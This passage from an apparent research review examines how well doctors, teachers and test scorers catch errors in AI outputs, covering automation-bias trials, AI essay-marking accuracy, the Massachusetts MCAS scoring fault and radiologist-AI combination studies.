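Ashoo takes the trial to mean that training in AI made no difference to automation bias. That goes too far, since every participant had taken the course, and as Bihorac says, there is no way to tell how much it helped. Physicians without it might have done worse still. The trial does show that 20 hours of training is not enough to make wrong recommendations harmless. (Members of the same group later tested a behavioural nudge on 72 physicians, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which belongs with the other ways of organising review.)

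The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show how much of the 14-point gap came from the harm of bad advice and how much from the loss of good advice. A physician who ignores a flawed recommendation gets no help from it, while one who receives a sound recommendation may learn something. The first would then score lower than the second even if nobody had been misled.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians in 13 US states to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure, first without help and then with an AI's predictions. A standard AI with explanations raised their accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). A systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points, making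 them less accurate than they were without help.

Jabbour and colleagues hoped explanations would protect clinicians, so they showed some of them which parts of the chest X-ray the AI had relied on. According to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some of these explanations showed the AI relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. That should have revealed the bias, but the clinicians' accuracy hardly recovered. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* mentions a similar failure with a tool for choosing psychiatric medicines, where explanations did not protect doctors from deliberately poor recommendations. Explanations also need checking, and a doctor who isn't examining the AI's answer critically has little reason to examine its explanation more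 closely.

### An AI that gets worse while doctors are using it

The physicians in those studies had to catch wrong answers from a system whose quality stayed the same. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians notice when the system itself is failing. The 48 physicians classified recorded heart sounds with help from an AI whose reliability was lowered in steps from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. In the last stage, when the AI was always wrong, the researchers also deliberately mismatched the sounds with what the physicians saw on the screen.

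In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) reports that the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse, and 18 (37.5%) said so when the researchers asked directly.

In the last stage, a physician could be right only by rejecting the AI's answer, so the physicians must have rejected it in at least 58% of cases. Even if the 18 who noticed the decline had answered every case correctly, the other 30 would still have had to be right about a third of the time. Many physicians therefore overruled the AI repeatedly without concluding that it was broken, or at least without telling anyone.

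Hospitals that rely on clinicians to report a failing tool should worry about this. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that organisations monitor thousands of decisions for patterns that no single reviewer can see.

The experiment tested one skill in a laboratory, and 38% of the participants were still in training. The AI they used also failed much more abruptly than most real systems do, so real failures could be harder to notice. A drop from 90% to 85% over a year gives a physician much less evidence that something is wrong. Asking some physicians to judge each recording before they saw the AI's answer did not improve their performance, which matters for how hospitals organise review.

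### Errors in everyday hospital work

Experiments with prepared cases don't settle how doctors handle errors an AI makes by itself in the records of their own patients. Some of the best evidence on this comes from a trial in a children's emergency department. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 153 children to receive discharge documents either assembled from a standard template or drafted by a language model that the hospital ran on its own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

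The drafts, all from one department, contained 22 additions that nothing in the child's record supported, and the doctors removed 18 of them (82%). The drafts also contained 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly, and the doctors caught only six of those (27%).

Yesil's explanation is that extra claims stand out, while a wrongly expanded abbreviation looks plausible. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) or morphine sulfate. A doctor who has just examined a child is likely to notice if the document adds a symptom the child never had. She may miss a wrong expansion because it looks like tidying up and because she, unlike the next doctor to read the document, already knows what the original note meant.

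Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing them, so a hospital that counted edits would have thought its review was working well. Someone had to compare the original drafts and the final documents with the children's records to find the errors that remained.

The missed errors seem to have done little harm. The researchers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential, and families understood the AI-assisted documents about as well as the conventional ones. But serious errors are rare, so 58 drafts from one hospital are too few to rule them out, and the trial didn't follow the children's health after discharge.

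Doctors have done much better at catching mistakes in dictation, where speech recognition software turns their spoken words into text. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in the resulting notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Transcription mistakes are probably easier to catch because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, whereas language models write fluent sentences even when they are wrong. According to the same review, omissions may be especially hard to find.

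Careful editing also takes time. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note, which would add up to an hour and a half a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients. In practice, many doctors seem to do much less. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which software listened to appointments and drafted the notes. In the 960 notes with data on editing, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words, and they left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%. Some specialties edited more than others, but a range this wide must also reflect different ideas about what reviewing involves. None of these figures measures how many errors remained.

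Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, seem at first to use AI much more safely. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed cases both with and without an AI system. Of the 5,264 diagnoses they made with the AI, 9.1% were right where they had been wrong without it, and 0.6% were wrong where they had been right. Twelve diagnoses (0.2%) met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error.

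That 0.2% is a share of all diagnoses, so it doesn't measure what share of the AI's errors reviewers catch. Suppose that in 1,000 cases the AI is wrong four times where the pathologist alone would have been right, and that she adopts two of the wrong answers. The harm rate is 0.2%, but she has caught only half of the errors that could have misled her. When an AI is rarely wrong, few patients come to harm even if reviewers are poor at catching its errors. Those reviewers may offer little protection if the AI becomes less accurate.

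In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), by contrast, medical experts who changed their minds to agree with an AI were wrong more often than right. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first by themselves and then with the AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to agree with the AI about whether the percentage was above or below 25%, correctly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38. The researchers therefore put the rate of automation bias at about 7% (38 of 560), again as a share of all assessments. Time pressure didn't make these mistakes more frequent, but it seemed to make the estimates less accurate when they happened.

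### Would a colleague's mistake mislead them just as often?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study how doctors reach diagnoses, dispute the usual interpretation of experiments in which bad AI advice makes doctors less accurate. They argue that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source, so these results don't show that doctors are especially susceptible to errors from machines. A referral letter with the wrong diagnosis might mislead them just as much.

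The objection applies to most of these studies. *Trust or Verify?*, the registration of the Pakistani trial, ties automation bias to suggestions from technology. To show that the technology was responsible, the researchers would have needed another group of physicians who received the same errors from a human colleague. But the trial compared flawed ChatGPT recommendations only with sound ones. Biro, Jabbour and Schlicker and their colleagues didn't include a human adviser either.

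*Do as AI say* reports an experiment that comes much closer to the right comparison. Physicians received chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. The radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but wrong advice still made the physicians as a group significantly less accurate whichever label it had, as one would expect from anchoring.

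*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* describes a related experiment in which all of the advice was correct. Physicians rated the advice more highly when it was labeled as coming from an AI, and they were most accurate when it had that label and included markings on the X-ray. The label can apparently make some difference, but these two experiments don't show a consistent preference for AI advice.

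Google's test of g-AMIE also gives the objection some support, since the panel approved of the reviewing physicians' decisions less often when a person, rather than the AI, had written the draft. The comparison is imperfect because the human drafts were less accurate and so harder to correct, but nothing in it suggests that physicians are good at checking human work.

So Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are probably right about much of the effect. But an experiment that changes only the label can't detect effects of how AI advice is written. A language model can support a mistaken suspicion of ALS with results from a test that nobody performed, and do so in confident, well-organised prose. A human colleague is unlikely to do this, so a doctor who is used to human mistakes may not think to check whether the test was done. None of these experiments compared typical AI errors with typical human errors,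 which researchers would have to do to find out whether this matters.

Bihorac also points out that when a resident (a doctor in specialist training) proposes ALS, she can ask which finding suggested it and what he makes of the drooping eyelids. She can ask a language model the same questions, but Ashoo notes that it will generate a plausible explanation that may have little to do with how it reached the answer. The resident's account may not be fully accurate either, but Bihorac knows him and can judge how well he usually reasons.

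If physicians miss two-thirds of the errors in AI-drafted messages, those errors reach patients whether the cause is trust in machines or a general difficulty with checking other people's work. But the cause affects what a hospital should do. If wrong suggestions from any source can mislead doctors, warning them about AI isn't enough, and the hospital needs to reduce the number of wrong suggestions or get doctors to look at the evidence for themselves.

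Rodman and Zwaan argue in *BMJ Quality & Safety* (summarised in *Human-AI dyads need new evaluation models*) that a bias in a language model doesn't automatically make the model defective. They think researchers should ask whether a doctor working with the model does better than a doctor reasoning alone.

### From written cases to real patients

Most of these experiments use vignettes, short written descriptions of a patient. Every participant sees the same case, so differences in their answers don't come from differences between patients, as they could in hospital records. The researchers also know exactly how many errors there were, while in a hospital they can count only the ones somebody eventually found.

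In return, the experiments usually present errors far more often than a useful clinical tool would make them.

| Study | How often the AI was wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to patients | 4 of 18 drafts (22%) | Physicians dealt with about 33% of the faulty drafts |
| Diagnosis in Pakistan, group with flawed recommendations | 3 of 6 cases (50%) | First-choice diagnosis right in roughly 62% of the flawed cases (estimate) |
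| Heart sounds, last stage | Every case (100%) | Physicians right in about 58% of cases |
| Discharge documents | 44 errors of two kinds in 58 drafts | Doctors corrected 55% of them |

The results can't be ranked against each other because they measure different things. In the first and last rows, doctors had to correct a text. In the other two rows, they only had to give the right answer, which they might have done without noticing that the AI's answer was wrong.

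An AI's errors can be this frequent even when researchers don't plant them. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence* describes a January 2021 trial at a Japanese medical university that used lists of ten possible diagnoses an AI had produced for each of 16 cases. In eight cases, the correct diagnosis wasn't on the list. A doctor who used such a tool at work would soon learn to distrust it. If doctors become less watchful as an AI becomes more reliable, as research on complacency suggests, they may catch a smaller share of a good clinical tool's errors than they did in these experiments. The heart-sound study complicates this argument, since most of its participants didn't report a decline in trust even when the AI was wrong every time.

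Other differences between an experiment and a clinic make mistakes easier to catch in the clinic. A doctor with a real patient can ask another question, repeat the examination or wait for a test result. She also knows that a mistake could hurt somebody, whereas a physician replying to a fictitious patient can't harm anyone and may therefore read less carefully. Other people may catch what she misses. A pharmacist might query the misspelt medicine, and the parents of the child with ketoacidosis might go to an emergency department when the "stomach bug" got worse. On the other hand, knowing that researchers are watching gives a participant a reason to be careful that she lacks at the end of a long shift.

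The choice of errors may matter more than any of this. Researchers measuring the danger to patients tend to choose serious, plausible errors, which may be either rarer or harder to spot than the ones an AI usually makes. In the discharge trial, doctors caught 82% of invented symptoms but 27% of wrong abbreviations in the same drafts. If the trial had planted only one of these kinds of error, the same doctors would have looked either reliable or careless, depending on which kind it was.

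A hospital therefore can't assume that its own catch rate matches one from a published study. Neely proposes that organisations add known errors to the work their reviewers see, measure how many they catch, and set thresholds at which the AI must leave the decision to a person. This would combine the known errors of an experiment with the time pressure and habits of ordinary work. A hospital would also have to make sure that the planted errors never reached a patient, since, judging by Biro's simulation, reviewers would miss many of them.

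## Do teachers correct AI marks that are wrong?

No outside fact determines what mark an essay deserves, so researchers compare the AI's mark with the one human examiners gave and count a large difference as an error by the AI. By that measure, AI marks for long essays are often wrong. There is much less evidence on whether teachers correct these marks than on whether doctors correct AI errors, and most of it comes from school tests in two American states and an experiment with Greek teachers.

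### How far AI marks differ from examiners' marks

Some of the best recent figures on accuracy come from *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpRaise, a research project led by the University of Cambridge. In March 2026, the researchers had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology essays from Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan universities. University staff had already marked all of the essays for the students' degrees. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, which may mark more accurately.

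British universities mark essays out of 100 and group the marks into classes. A First is 70 or above, an upper second is 60–69, a lower second is 50–59 and a Third is 40–49. The researchers tried 27 versions of the marking instructions on a fifth of the essays, chose the version that worked best for each model, and then tested the models on the other 608. The table compares a weighted average of the three models' marks with the human marks.

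| University | Essays tested | AI mark in the same class as the human mark | Average distance from the human mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | 63.2% | 5.2 points |
| Nottingham | 138 | 52.9% | 5.2 points |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | 34.9% | 8.3 points |

The University of Cambridge's summary, *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, reports that the AI chose the right class around half the time, which is correct if each university counts equally. But Manchester Metropolitan supplied more than half of the 608 essays, and the AI chose the right class for only about 44% of the full set.

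All three models bunched their marks in the middle. When human markers put two essays ten points apart, the models put them only about three points apart on average. Essays that people had marked between 60 and 64 received nearly the right mark. Those below 50 received about 12 points too many and Firsts about 12 too few, an error wider than a degree class.

Some of this error may come from the human marks. Each essay had only one agreed mark, and in earlier studies of psychology degrees, correlations between two human markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. Some essays with very high marks were probably marked generously, so even an ideal second marker would tend to give them slightly lower marks, but this is unlikely to account for a shortfall of 12 points.

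Corsi and colleagues told the models to avoid bunching their marks, but this improved none of them and made Claude less accurate. Giving the models the university's full marking criteria didn't help either, and it made Gemini considerably worse. The researchers also stretched the marks afterwards to match the spread of human marks, but this also magnified the models' other mistakes, and the average error grew.

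When a second AI model agrees with the first one's mark, this may reassure a teacher more than it should. In this study, all three models erred in the same direction on 63% of the essays, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were unrelated. They also agreed with each other most closely at Manchester Metropolitan, where they were least accurate. Asking the same model again is no better, since the models gave nearly the same marks each time.

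The AI marks also depended more than the human marks on surface features of the writing. Measures such as length, vocabulary and sentence structure, together with the student's university, explained 38.5% of the variation in the combined AI marks and 11.1% of the variation in human marks. Averaging several models exaggerates this difference somewhat, but it held for each model separately. Both the AI and the human markers rewarded long essays and wide vocabulary, so the University of Cambridge's summary is a little misleading when it contrasts them on these points. Only complex sentences raised the AI marks without detectably affecting the human ones.

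*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* compared marks from two versions of ChatGPT with human marks for 50 bioscience essays. The AI typically gave higher marks than people did, according to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026). In the psychology study, by contrast, all three models marked too low on average, by between about one and four points depending on the model and the university. So a teacher can't rely on a simple rule such as adding three points to every AI mark.

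Nobody in the psychology study reviewed the AI's marks, so the study measured how often the AI was wrong but not how often teachers would catch its errors. Still, an error rate this high makes review easy to justify. If the AI puts 56% of essays in the wrong class, a teacher who wrongly changes 10% of the correct classes needs to correct only about 8% of the wrong ones to offset those mistakes, which almost any teacher could do. However, if she corrected half of the wrong classes while still wrongly changing 10% of the correct ones, about a third of the essays would end up in the wrong class.

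Correcting even half of the wrong marks may be harder than it sounds. If an AI gives 61 to an essay worth 73, the teacher can't tell from the number alone that it is wrong, because 61 is an ordinary mark. She will notice only if she reads the essay closely enough to see that it is excellent.

### What re-reading a tenth of the essays missed in Massachusetts

State tests in the United States use automated scoring on a much larger scale, usually with people checking a sample. *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, from the Massachusetts education department (DESE), explains how the state scores the English essays in its Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS). Trained people first score thousands of essays, which the computer system uses as its model. For grades 3 to 8, the computer then scores the essays and people re-read 10% of them. In grade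 10, the computer and a person both score every essay.

In summer 2025 the department sent schools their preliminary results and gave them time to report problems. A teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some scores didn't fit the essays and told the principal and district officials. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent in Lowell, re-read three of the essays, according to Boston.com's article *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. One score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had scored 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6.

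The state's testing contractor, Cognia, then investigated and arranged for the affected essays to be rescored, about 1,400 out of 750,000 (0.19%). The department blamed a temporary technical issue and said it had affected an average of one or two students per district across 145 districts. That average is inconsistent with the other figures, because 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly ten per district.

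The people re-reading essays should have seen the problem before the teacher did. If they re-read a random 10% of all the essays, they would have read about 140 of the 1,400 faulty ones, usually between about 118 and 162. The probability of reading none is effectively zero (0.9^1,400). Yet the department says it learned of the problem during the period when schools could report errors.

The fault may have arisen after the re-reading, or in a batch of essays that the sample didn't cover. Or the re-readers may have disagreed with the computer about these essays without anyone realising that the disagreements had a common cause. They would have re-read about 75,000 essays, of which only one in 536 had a faulty score. Trained scorers often differ by a point, so most small errors would have looked like ordinary disagreement, but even a single 0 that should have been a 6 ought to have prompted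 an investigation. It isn't clear from the department's brief explanation which of these happened.

Crocker-Roberge suggested that having people score 10% of the essays might not be enough. Even if they scored perfectly, they would have left about 1,260 of the 1,400 faulty scores uncorrected. A 10% sample is mainly useful for detecting that the system is malfunctioning. But if people didn't notice the problem after scoring 140 faulty essays, they might not have noticed it after 280 either. A larger sample would probably help less than a rule that someone must investigate whenever a person's score and the computer's differ by, say, three points or more.

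The Lowell teacher had an advantage over the re-readers, who were hired to score anonymous essays. A teacher who has read a child's work all year will be surprised by a zero, and she has a reason to care about that child's score. Teachers are therefore a useful last check on state tests, but not a dependable one, because they can catch errors this way only if they compare the essays with the scores.

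Some of the errors may have been less obvious. A newsletter from ClassCloud, an AI company that works with schools, reports that Crocker-Roberge later reviewed nearly 1,000 essays and found that the AI had taken off points without good reason, for instance when students quoted the passage without quotation marks. ClassCloud is a weaker source than the state or Boston.com, but if it is right, some of the wrong scores looked like strict marking, and a re-reader could easily have let them pass.

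### Who asks for a second look?

Texas has used an automated engine to score written answers on its STAAR tests since December 2023, with people reviewing a quarter of the scores. State officials distinguish the engine from generative AI such as ChatGPT. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that schools asked for 64,489 reading answers to be rescored in spring 2026, up from 21,620 the year before and 2,758 in 2024. People did all the rescoring, and the state raised more than 13,300 scores, about one for every five requests.

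The computer had given 58% of the scores that the state raised, and people had given the other 42%. If people originally scored about a quarter of the answers, and schools challenged both kinds equally often, then the human scores needed raising roughly twice as often as the computer's. This suggests that schools would still find many mistakes to challenge if the state stopped using the computer, though it doesn't prove that people were worse at scoring, because they may have scored the more difficult answers.

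Fewer than 0.5% of all open-ended reading answers changed score, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026). This figure leaves out wrong scores that nobody challenged, so it isn't an error rate. When rescoring requests tripled, corrections doubled, so schools had probably left thousands of low scores unchallenged the year before.

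Challenges like these also mostly find scores that are too low, because schools and students have little reason to question a score that seems too high. In CT Mirror, a Connecticut high school student describes how an AI marker gave them one point out of three on two psychology questions. The student worked out that the AI had penalised an answer for citing several pieces of evidence when the question had asked for "at least one".

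### A planted mark of five out of ten

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an online experiment that tested whether 1,339 working teachers in Greece would leave a wrong mark unchanged. Each teacher saw a student's exercise in a suitable subject with a deliberately wrong mark of 5 out of 10, then entered the mark they thought the exercise deserved.

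The exercise had five parts, and the page stated whether each part was correct. Some teachers saw four correct parts, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. The others saw one correct part, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers also told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI grading system. They had chosen the mark themselves, so any difference between the colleague group and the AI group must come from the label or from chance.

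The researchers measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair mark, whether above or below it. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points away. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Planted mark of 5 | Fair mark | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label | Adjusted difference (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.384 | 1.584 | 0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
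| Too lenient | 2 | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

On harsh marks, teachers ended up further from the fair mark when they thought an AI had given the 5. Goulas and colleagues describe the gap as 22% larger, which is the adjusted difference of 0.300 divided by 1.384. The adjustment accounts for teachers' subjects, counties and other characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.200, or about 14%, which is also well within the plausible range. Either way, the label made a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 points on a ten-point scale.

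The researchers detected no difference between the labels on lenient marks, but the range is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one on harsh marks. An analysis of all the teachers together provides better evidence that the direction of the error matters. In that analysis, the label's effect was significantly greater on harsh marks than on lenient ones.

### Most of the error had nothing to do with AI

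Teachers corrected wrong marks poorly even when they thought a colleague had given them. They could have found the fair mark by counting the correct parts and multiplying by two, but the average teacher left 46% of the three-point error in place on harsh marks and 64% on lenient ones. Changing the label to "AI" raised the figure for harsh marks only slightly, to 53%.

These averages don't show what share of teachers caught the error, because different behaviour can produce the same average. If every teacher either kept the 5 or gave the fair mark, then 54% corrected a colleague's harsh mark and 47% corrected an AI's. But if every teacher settled on something like 6.5, then all of them noticed that the mark was too low and none of them fully corrected it. The actual behaviour was probably a mixture of the two.

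Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the gap to anchoring on the 5. In the classic demonstration of anchoring, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65 before asking people to estimate a quantity (Collins, 2025, *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*). The number on the wheel had no bearing on the right answer, so moving towards it was clearly a mistake. But a mark from a colleague or a reasonably accurate AI usually carries information, so a teacher who is unsure about an essay may be right to move towards it. This reason did not apply to the Greek teachers, because the page already showed them which parts were correct.

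However, the experiment can't measure anchoring exactly, because no teachers marked the same exercise without seeing a 5. Some teachers may simply have been generous. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, points out that generosity would move a teacher closer to the fair mark of 8 but further from the fair mark of 2. That could explain why the gaps were larger on lenient marks.

A rough calculation separates the two influences. Suppose the 5 pulls every mark *a* points towards it and generosity raises every mark by *g* points. The gap is then *a* − *g* on harsh marks and *a* + *g* on lenient ones. This gives a pull of about 1.66 points and generosity of about 0.27 with the "colleague" label, and about 1.70 and 0.11 with the "AI" label. These figures assume that the 5 pulls equally in both directions and that few teachers went past the fair mark.

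If that is roughly right, the 5 influenced teachers just as much whether they were told it came from an AI or a colleague, and the AI label mainly made them less generous. They may have felt less need to soften a machine's mark than a colleague's. But the results for lenient marks are too uncertain to show this with any confidence. A trial registered as *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* could help, since its design includes teachers who see no AI suggestion as well as teachers who see accurate or inaccurate ones.

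Unlike most of the studies of doctors, the Greek experiment also included a comparison with mistakes from a human colleague. Its results largely support the objection that wrong information misleads experts whatever its source. The label had some effect, but if a school removed it and changed nothing else, teachers would still leave about half of an obvious error in place.

### Does strictness look like competence?

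After entering their marks, teachers rated whoever had supposedly given the 5 on ability, fairness, good intentions, responsibility and how well they understood the reasoning behind the mark. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings to explain why the AI label mattered on harsh marks. They think teachers see a strict AI as competent and so let its mark stand, but don't see a lenient AI that way. "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," Megalokonomou said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*.

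The statistical support for this is a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. Perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks and perceived responsibility for about 47%. These add up to more than 100% because the factors overlap and the researchers analysed each one separately.

This explanation may be wrong, because teachers gave the ratings after they had decided on a mark, and that decision may have influenced the ratings. As Silicon Canals notes, a teacher who has just left a 5 unchanged has a reason to say that the marker was capable. Goulas and colleagues call their own analysis suggestive.

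The paper also describes the ratings in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In one passage, teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's on both harsh and lenient marks, though the gap was smaller on harsh ones. In another, they rated the marker's ability higher on harsh marks when the marker was labelled as AI. If the first description is correct, teachers still thought the AI was less able than a colleague when it marked harshly, so it is unclear why they would defer to it more.

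The effect occurred even though teachers were generally sceptical about AI. On a scale from −5 to 5, their average belief that AI can mark fairly was 0.03, and their willingness to let it mark was −1.03. The effect on harsh marks was statistically significant among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those who rated their own technological skills highly. It was small and not significant among the others. The ranges for some of these groups overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish that the groups really differ. Monash Business School nevertheless emphasises the pattern, because schools might expect their younger and more technically confident teachers to be the best reviewers.

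### From ticks on a screen to a pile of essays

The Greek task was much easier than real marking, because the researchers had already done the hard part of deciding which answers were correct. They did this to find out whether teachers would overrule a mark that was plainly wrong. A teacher reviewing a psychology essay has to find the error first, and with dozens of essays to finish, she may not look very carefully.

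As in most of the experiments with doctors, the answers didn't affect any real people, so teachers may have been less careful than usual. The median teacher finished the survey in about seven minutes, and the only reward was a donation of €0.50 to charity. The experiment also covered only one country, and it can't show whether teachers learn to distrust an AI that keeps getting marks wrong, because it included only one mark per teacher.

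Still, the planted errors resemble the ones the models made on university essays. Giving a 5 to work worth 8 or 2 pulls the mark towards the middle, as the models did with Firsts and Thirds. If teachers corrected only half of such an error, an essay worth 74 that the AI marked at 62 would end up at 68, and the student would still miss a First. This is only an illustration, since nobody has run the Greek experiment with real essays and degree marks.

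Students with harsh marks have a reason to complain, and the Texas figures show that complaints can lead to thousands of corrections. Lenient marks are less likely to get this second check, and the Greek teachers corrected less of the error in lenient marks than in harsh ones, whichever label they saw. To find such errors, a school would have to re-read some essays whose marks nobody has questioned, including some with high marks.

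## Is a person with AI more accurate than either alone?

A reviewer who corrects half of an AI's errors can still make the results less accurate by changing enough right answers to wrong ones. To find out whether this happens, researchers need to measure the accuracy of the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together on the same cases.

Suppose doctors diagnose 75% of cases correctly by themselves and 82% with an AI's help, while the AI by itself gets 88% right. A trial that compares only the first two figures will show that AI makes doctors seven percentage points more accurate, but not that the doctors make the AI six points less accurate. A hospital can use that trial to decide whether to give its doctors the AI. It also needs to compare doctors using the AI with the AI alone to learn whether the doctors' review improves the AI's answers.

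Many trials don't compare a person using AI with the AI alone. The Kenyan trials of AI Consult compared clinicians with and without the tool, and the British tutoring trial compared supervised LearnLM with human tutors. Testing the AI alone would have meant leaving real patients and children to an unsupervised system. Researchers who use old cases can test the AI alone without this problem.

### Radiologists with a better reader beside them

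Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, made all three measurements with 227 professional radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists estimated how likely each patient was to have various conditions and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. They saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, an AI's estimates, or both. The AI was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and used only the image.

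Chest conditions often have no definitive test, so five experienced chest specialists from another hospital supplied the right answers. A condition counted as present if their average estimate of its probability was above 50%. The main results cover two broad categories: cloudy areas in the lungs (airspace opacity) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

Given one X-ray with a condition and one without, the AI would give the first a higher probability of the condition about 85% of the time. It was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. When they saw the AI's estimates, their own moved about 18% closer to them but did not become more accurate on average. The radiologists became more accurate when the AI rated a condition very unlikely and less accurate when its estimate was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out. Seeing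 the patient's clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes radiologists made when combining the AI's estimate with their own. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight, and they treated it as independent evidence even though both estimates were based largely on the same X-ray.

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an opacity at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then gives a result that is eight times as common in patients with an opacity as in patients without one. If the result is based on something she knows nothing about, she should multiply her odds by eight, which gives 2 to 1, or 67%. But if it is based only on a faint shadow she has already taken into account, it adds no information, and she should stay at 20%.

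The researchers describe what radiologists do instead with this equation:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

The strength of the evidence is the factor of eight in the example. Someone who reasoned perfectly would set both *b* and *d* to 1 and adjust the factor for whatever she already knew. The model that best fitted the radiologists' answers had *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88, with no adjustment for what they already knew. With those weights, the radiologist in the example ends up at about 34% whether the AI has detected something new or the same shadow she saw. That is far too low in the first case and too high in the second. Telling her to trust the AI more would help in the first case but increase her error in the second.

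Automation bias and the finding that people give the AI too little weight can both be true. When experimenters plant errors in the AI's advice, any movement towards that advice counts as a mistake. A doctor who moves a little towards the AI's advice in every case will therefore seem to trust it too much in those experiments, and too little in an experiment where the AI is usually right.

Danish doctors made similar mistakes in a survey experiment. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, asked 372 primary care physicians to judge written cases of possible urinary tract infection before and after seeing a test result. Some were told that the result came from an AI and others that it came from a dipstick, the usual quick urine test. The two were equally accurate, but physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI. Those who saw the AI's result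 along with another that repeated the same information tended to count that information twice.

### Give each case to one or the other?

If radiologists can't combine the AI's estimate with their own reading well, a hospital may do better to let one or the other decide a case alone. Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether the AI alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with the AI should decide each case, given the AI's estimate, the cost of a radiologist's time and the cost of a missed diagnosis.

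For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case alone if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a miss costs much more, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, but mostly without seeing the AI's estimate. In these cases, the AI is unsure and radiologists do better than it does. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, it was more accurate alone than radiologists who had its help. Radiologists also took slightly longer with the AI's help.

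The best division of cases between radiologists and AI would lead to fewer serious mistakes than having a radiologist read every case, and would save about half of the $10 cost of each reading. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists should mostly work "next to as opposed to with AI".

Their calculation covers only one condition at a time, which limits its use in a hospital. An X-ray that the AI has cleared of opacities might still show a broken rib, which somebody has to look for. The radiologists also had little time to get used to the AI. If training taught them to combine the evidence properly, the same calculation would assign many more cases to a radiologist with AI. An ideal combination of the radiologist's reading and the AI's would have ranked the pair of X-rays correctly about 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the AI alone. The researchers also caution that their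 conclusion may not apply to generative AI, which gives reasons and text, whereas their system gave only a probability.

### Doctors who leave out the AI's good advice

A language model can do more than estimate a probability, and a doctor can question it. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; extended in 2026 with a randomised trial) compared general physicians with and without AI and also scored AI systems working alone. It used 100 cases based on real requests for advice from primary care doctors to specialists. For each case, at least three physicians rated a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a scan or starting a medicine, by how much each would help or harm the patient.

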